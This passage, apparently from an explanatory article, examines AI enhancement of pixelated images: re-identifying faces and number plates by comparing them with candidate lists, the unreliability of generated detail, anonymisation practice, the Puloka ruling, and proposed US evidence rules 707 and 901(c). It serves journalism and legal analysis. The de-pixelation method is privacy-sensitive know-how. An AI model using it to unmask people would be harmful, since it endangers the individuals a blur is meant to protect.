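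The investigator in this example has several advantages, including a list that contains the right person and photographs that match the pixelated picture in pose and lighting. In a list of a million people, about 30 wrong people would fit the picture better than the right one. If the right person were missing, some grid would still be the closest, so the investigator would need a minimum standard for a match.

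The same method works on pixelated text, often more easily. Someone who knows the font can pixelate every possible character and compare the results with the picture. A number plate has only a few dozen possible characters for each position.

It is better to compare the pixelated picture directly with the faces on the list than to generate a face from it and search the list for that face. The generated face contains no more information about the person than the pixelated picture does, by the data-processing inequality, and the search may match a feature that the generator invented.

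The shooting of Renee Good is a poor example of a recovered identity, although anlen and Ivens use it as one. They write that AI turned a partly hidden face into one that people could potentially compare with databases. But a mask covered part of the face, so the camera never recorded that part, and the completed face circulated with the names of uninvolved men. The case better supports another of their points, that an opaque cover removes information that a blur leaves in the image.

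The experts anlen and Ivens consulted recommended covering faces, tattoos and number plates with solid blocks of colour. A block protects only what it covers, and it can make the people in a photograph seem less human. Another suggestion was to replace the face with a generated one before blurring it. When anlen and Ivens tried this with a child crying in an ambulance, the result was the face of an older man who seemed to be screaming in pain. With this method, the real face no longer affects the blurred pixels, but the generated face might resemble another real person, and human rights organisations could lose credibility by altering evidence.

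### Enhanced pictures in court

In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in King County, the defence offered a phone video that its expert had enhanced with commercial AI software. The judge excluded the enhanced version. Washington courts require that the relevant experts generally accept a new scientific method, and the judge found that forensic video analysts had not accepted this one.

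US federal courts have no special rule for AI-generated detail offered as evidence. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party that offers AI output without an expert usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic. An expert's opinion has to meet the stricter Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts or data and reliable methods reliably applied to the case. If an analyst testified that a few blurred pixels showed a gun, the other side could question the reasoning. If a program enhanced the picture by drawing in the gun, the jury would see a similar inference as though it were part of the scene.

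Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft. The Department of Justice opposed it. Some critics thought the rule could make ordinary surveillance footage harder to use, while others said it would not help when a party denies having used AI.

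The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new version, which would require a party to give notice and, ordinarily, to have an expert explain how the system produced the evidence reliably. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

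Under the accompanying note, a court would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. Both questions concern prior mismatch, because an upscaler with a low average error on clear portraits may still be unreliable on a frame shot on a street at night. The court would also consider whether the other side can reproduce the output and whether independent evaluators have access to the system.

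A separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers deepfakes, which are fabricated items that a party presents as authentic. The party objecting to an item would first have to provide evidence that generative AI had fabricated it "in whole or in part". The party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The words "in part" could cover a real video frame with an invented object. The committee has not proposed this draft for adoption either. Few courts have faced the problem, and 15 judges in a federal survey reported a deepfake issue.

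The committee heard from outside experts on 15 October 2026. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Photographs raise the same difficulty, because nearly all commercial smartphones process their pictures. A broad definition could cover most phone photographs, while a narrow one could miss a camera that adds detail automatically. By early November, Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking project.

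### Checking an enhanced picture

The most important precaution is to keep the original and show it next to the enhanced version. Comparing the two at the same size may reveal that the program enlarged a fire or broadened someone's shoulders, but not that it added false detail that disappears when the enhanced version is shrunk to the original's size. Other people can also enhance the original with a different program or compare it with other frames and cameras, as reporters did with the videos of Pretti.

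To judge whether an object is a phone or a gun, an analyst can put each one into the scene, apply the forward operator and compare the results with the original frame. If both fit about equally well, the analyst cannot tell from the frame which object it was, however sharp the enhanced version looks. This test is more informative than a single enhancement, but the forward operator must model the camera well, and the true object must be among those tested.

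Showing several posterior samples can also reveal ambiguity. In the number plate example, where the less likely character has a probability of 25%, five samples will all show the more likely character 24% of the time, and ten samples will do so about 6% of the time. Even if all ten agree, their agreement is weak evidence if they share a wrong prior or a mistaken tag.

The person who made the picture should state the model and version, the prompt, the settings, the random seed and the number of results they discarded. A prompt that mentions a gun can put one in the picture, and someone who generates ten versions and publishes the most dramatic one has influenced the result even if the prompt was neutral. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed rules that would require some of this disclosure in civil cases. According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence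 Arriving Soon* (2026), parties would have to disclose the AI system, how its developers trained it and the prompts.
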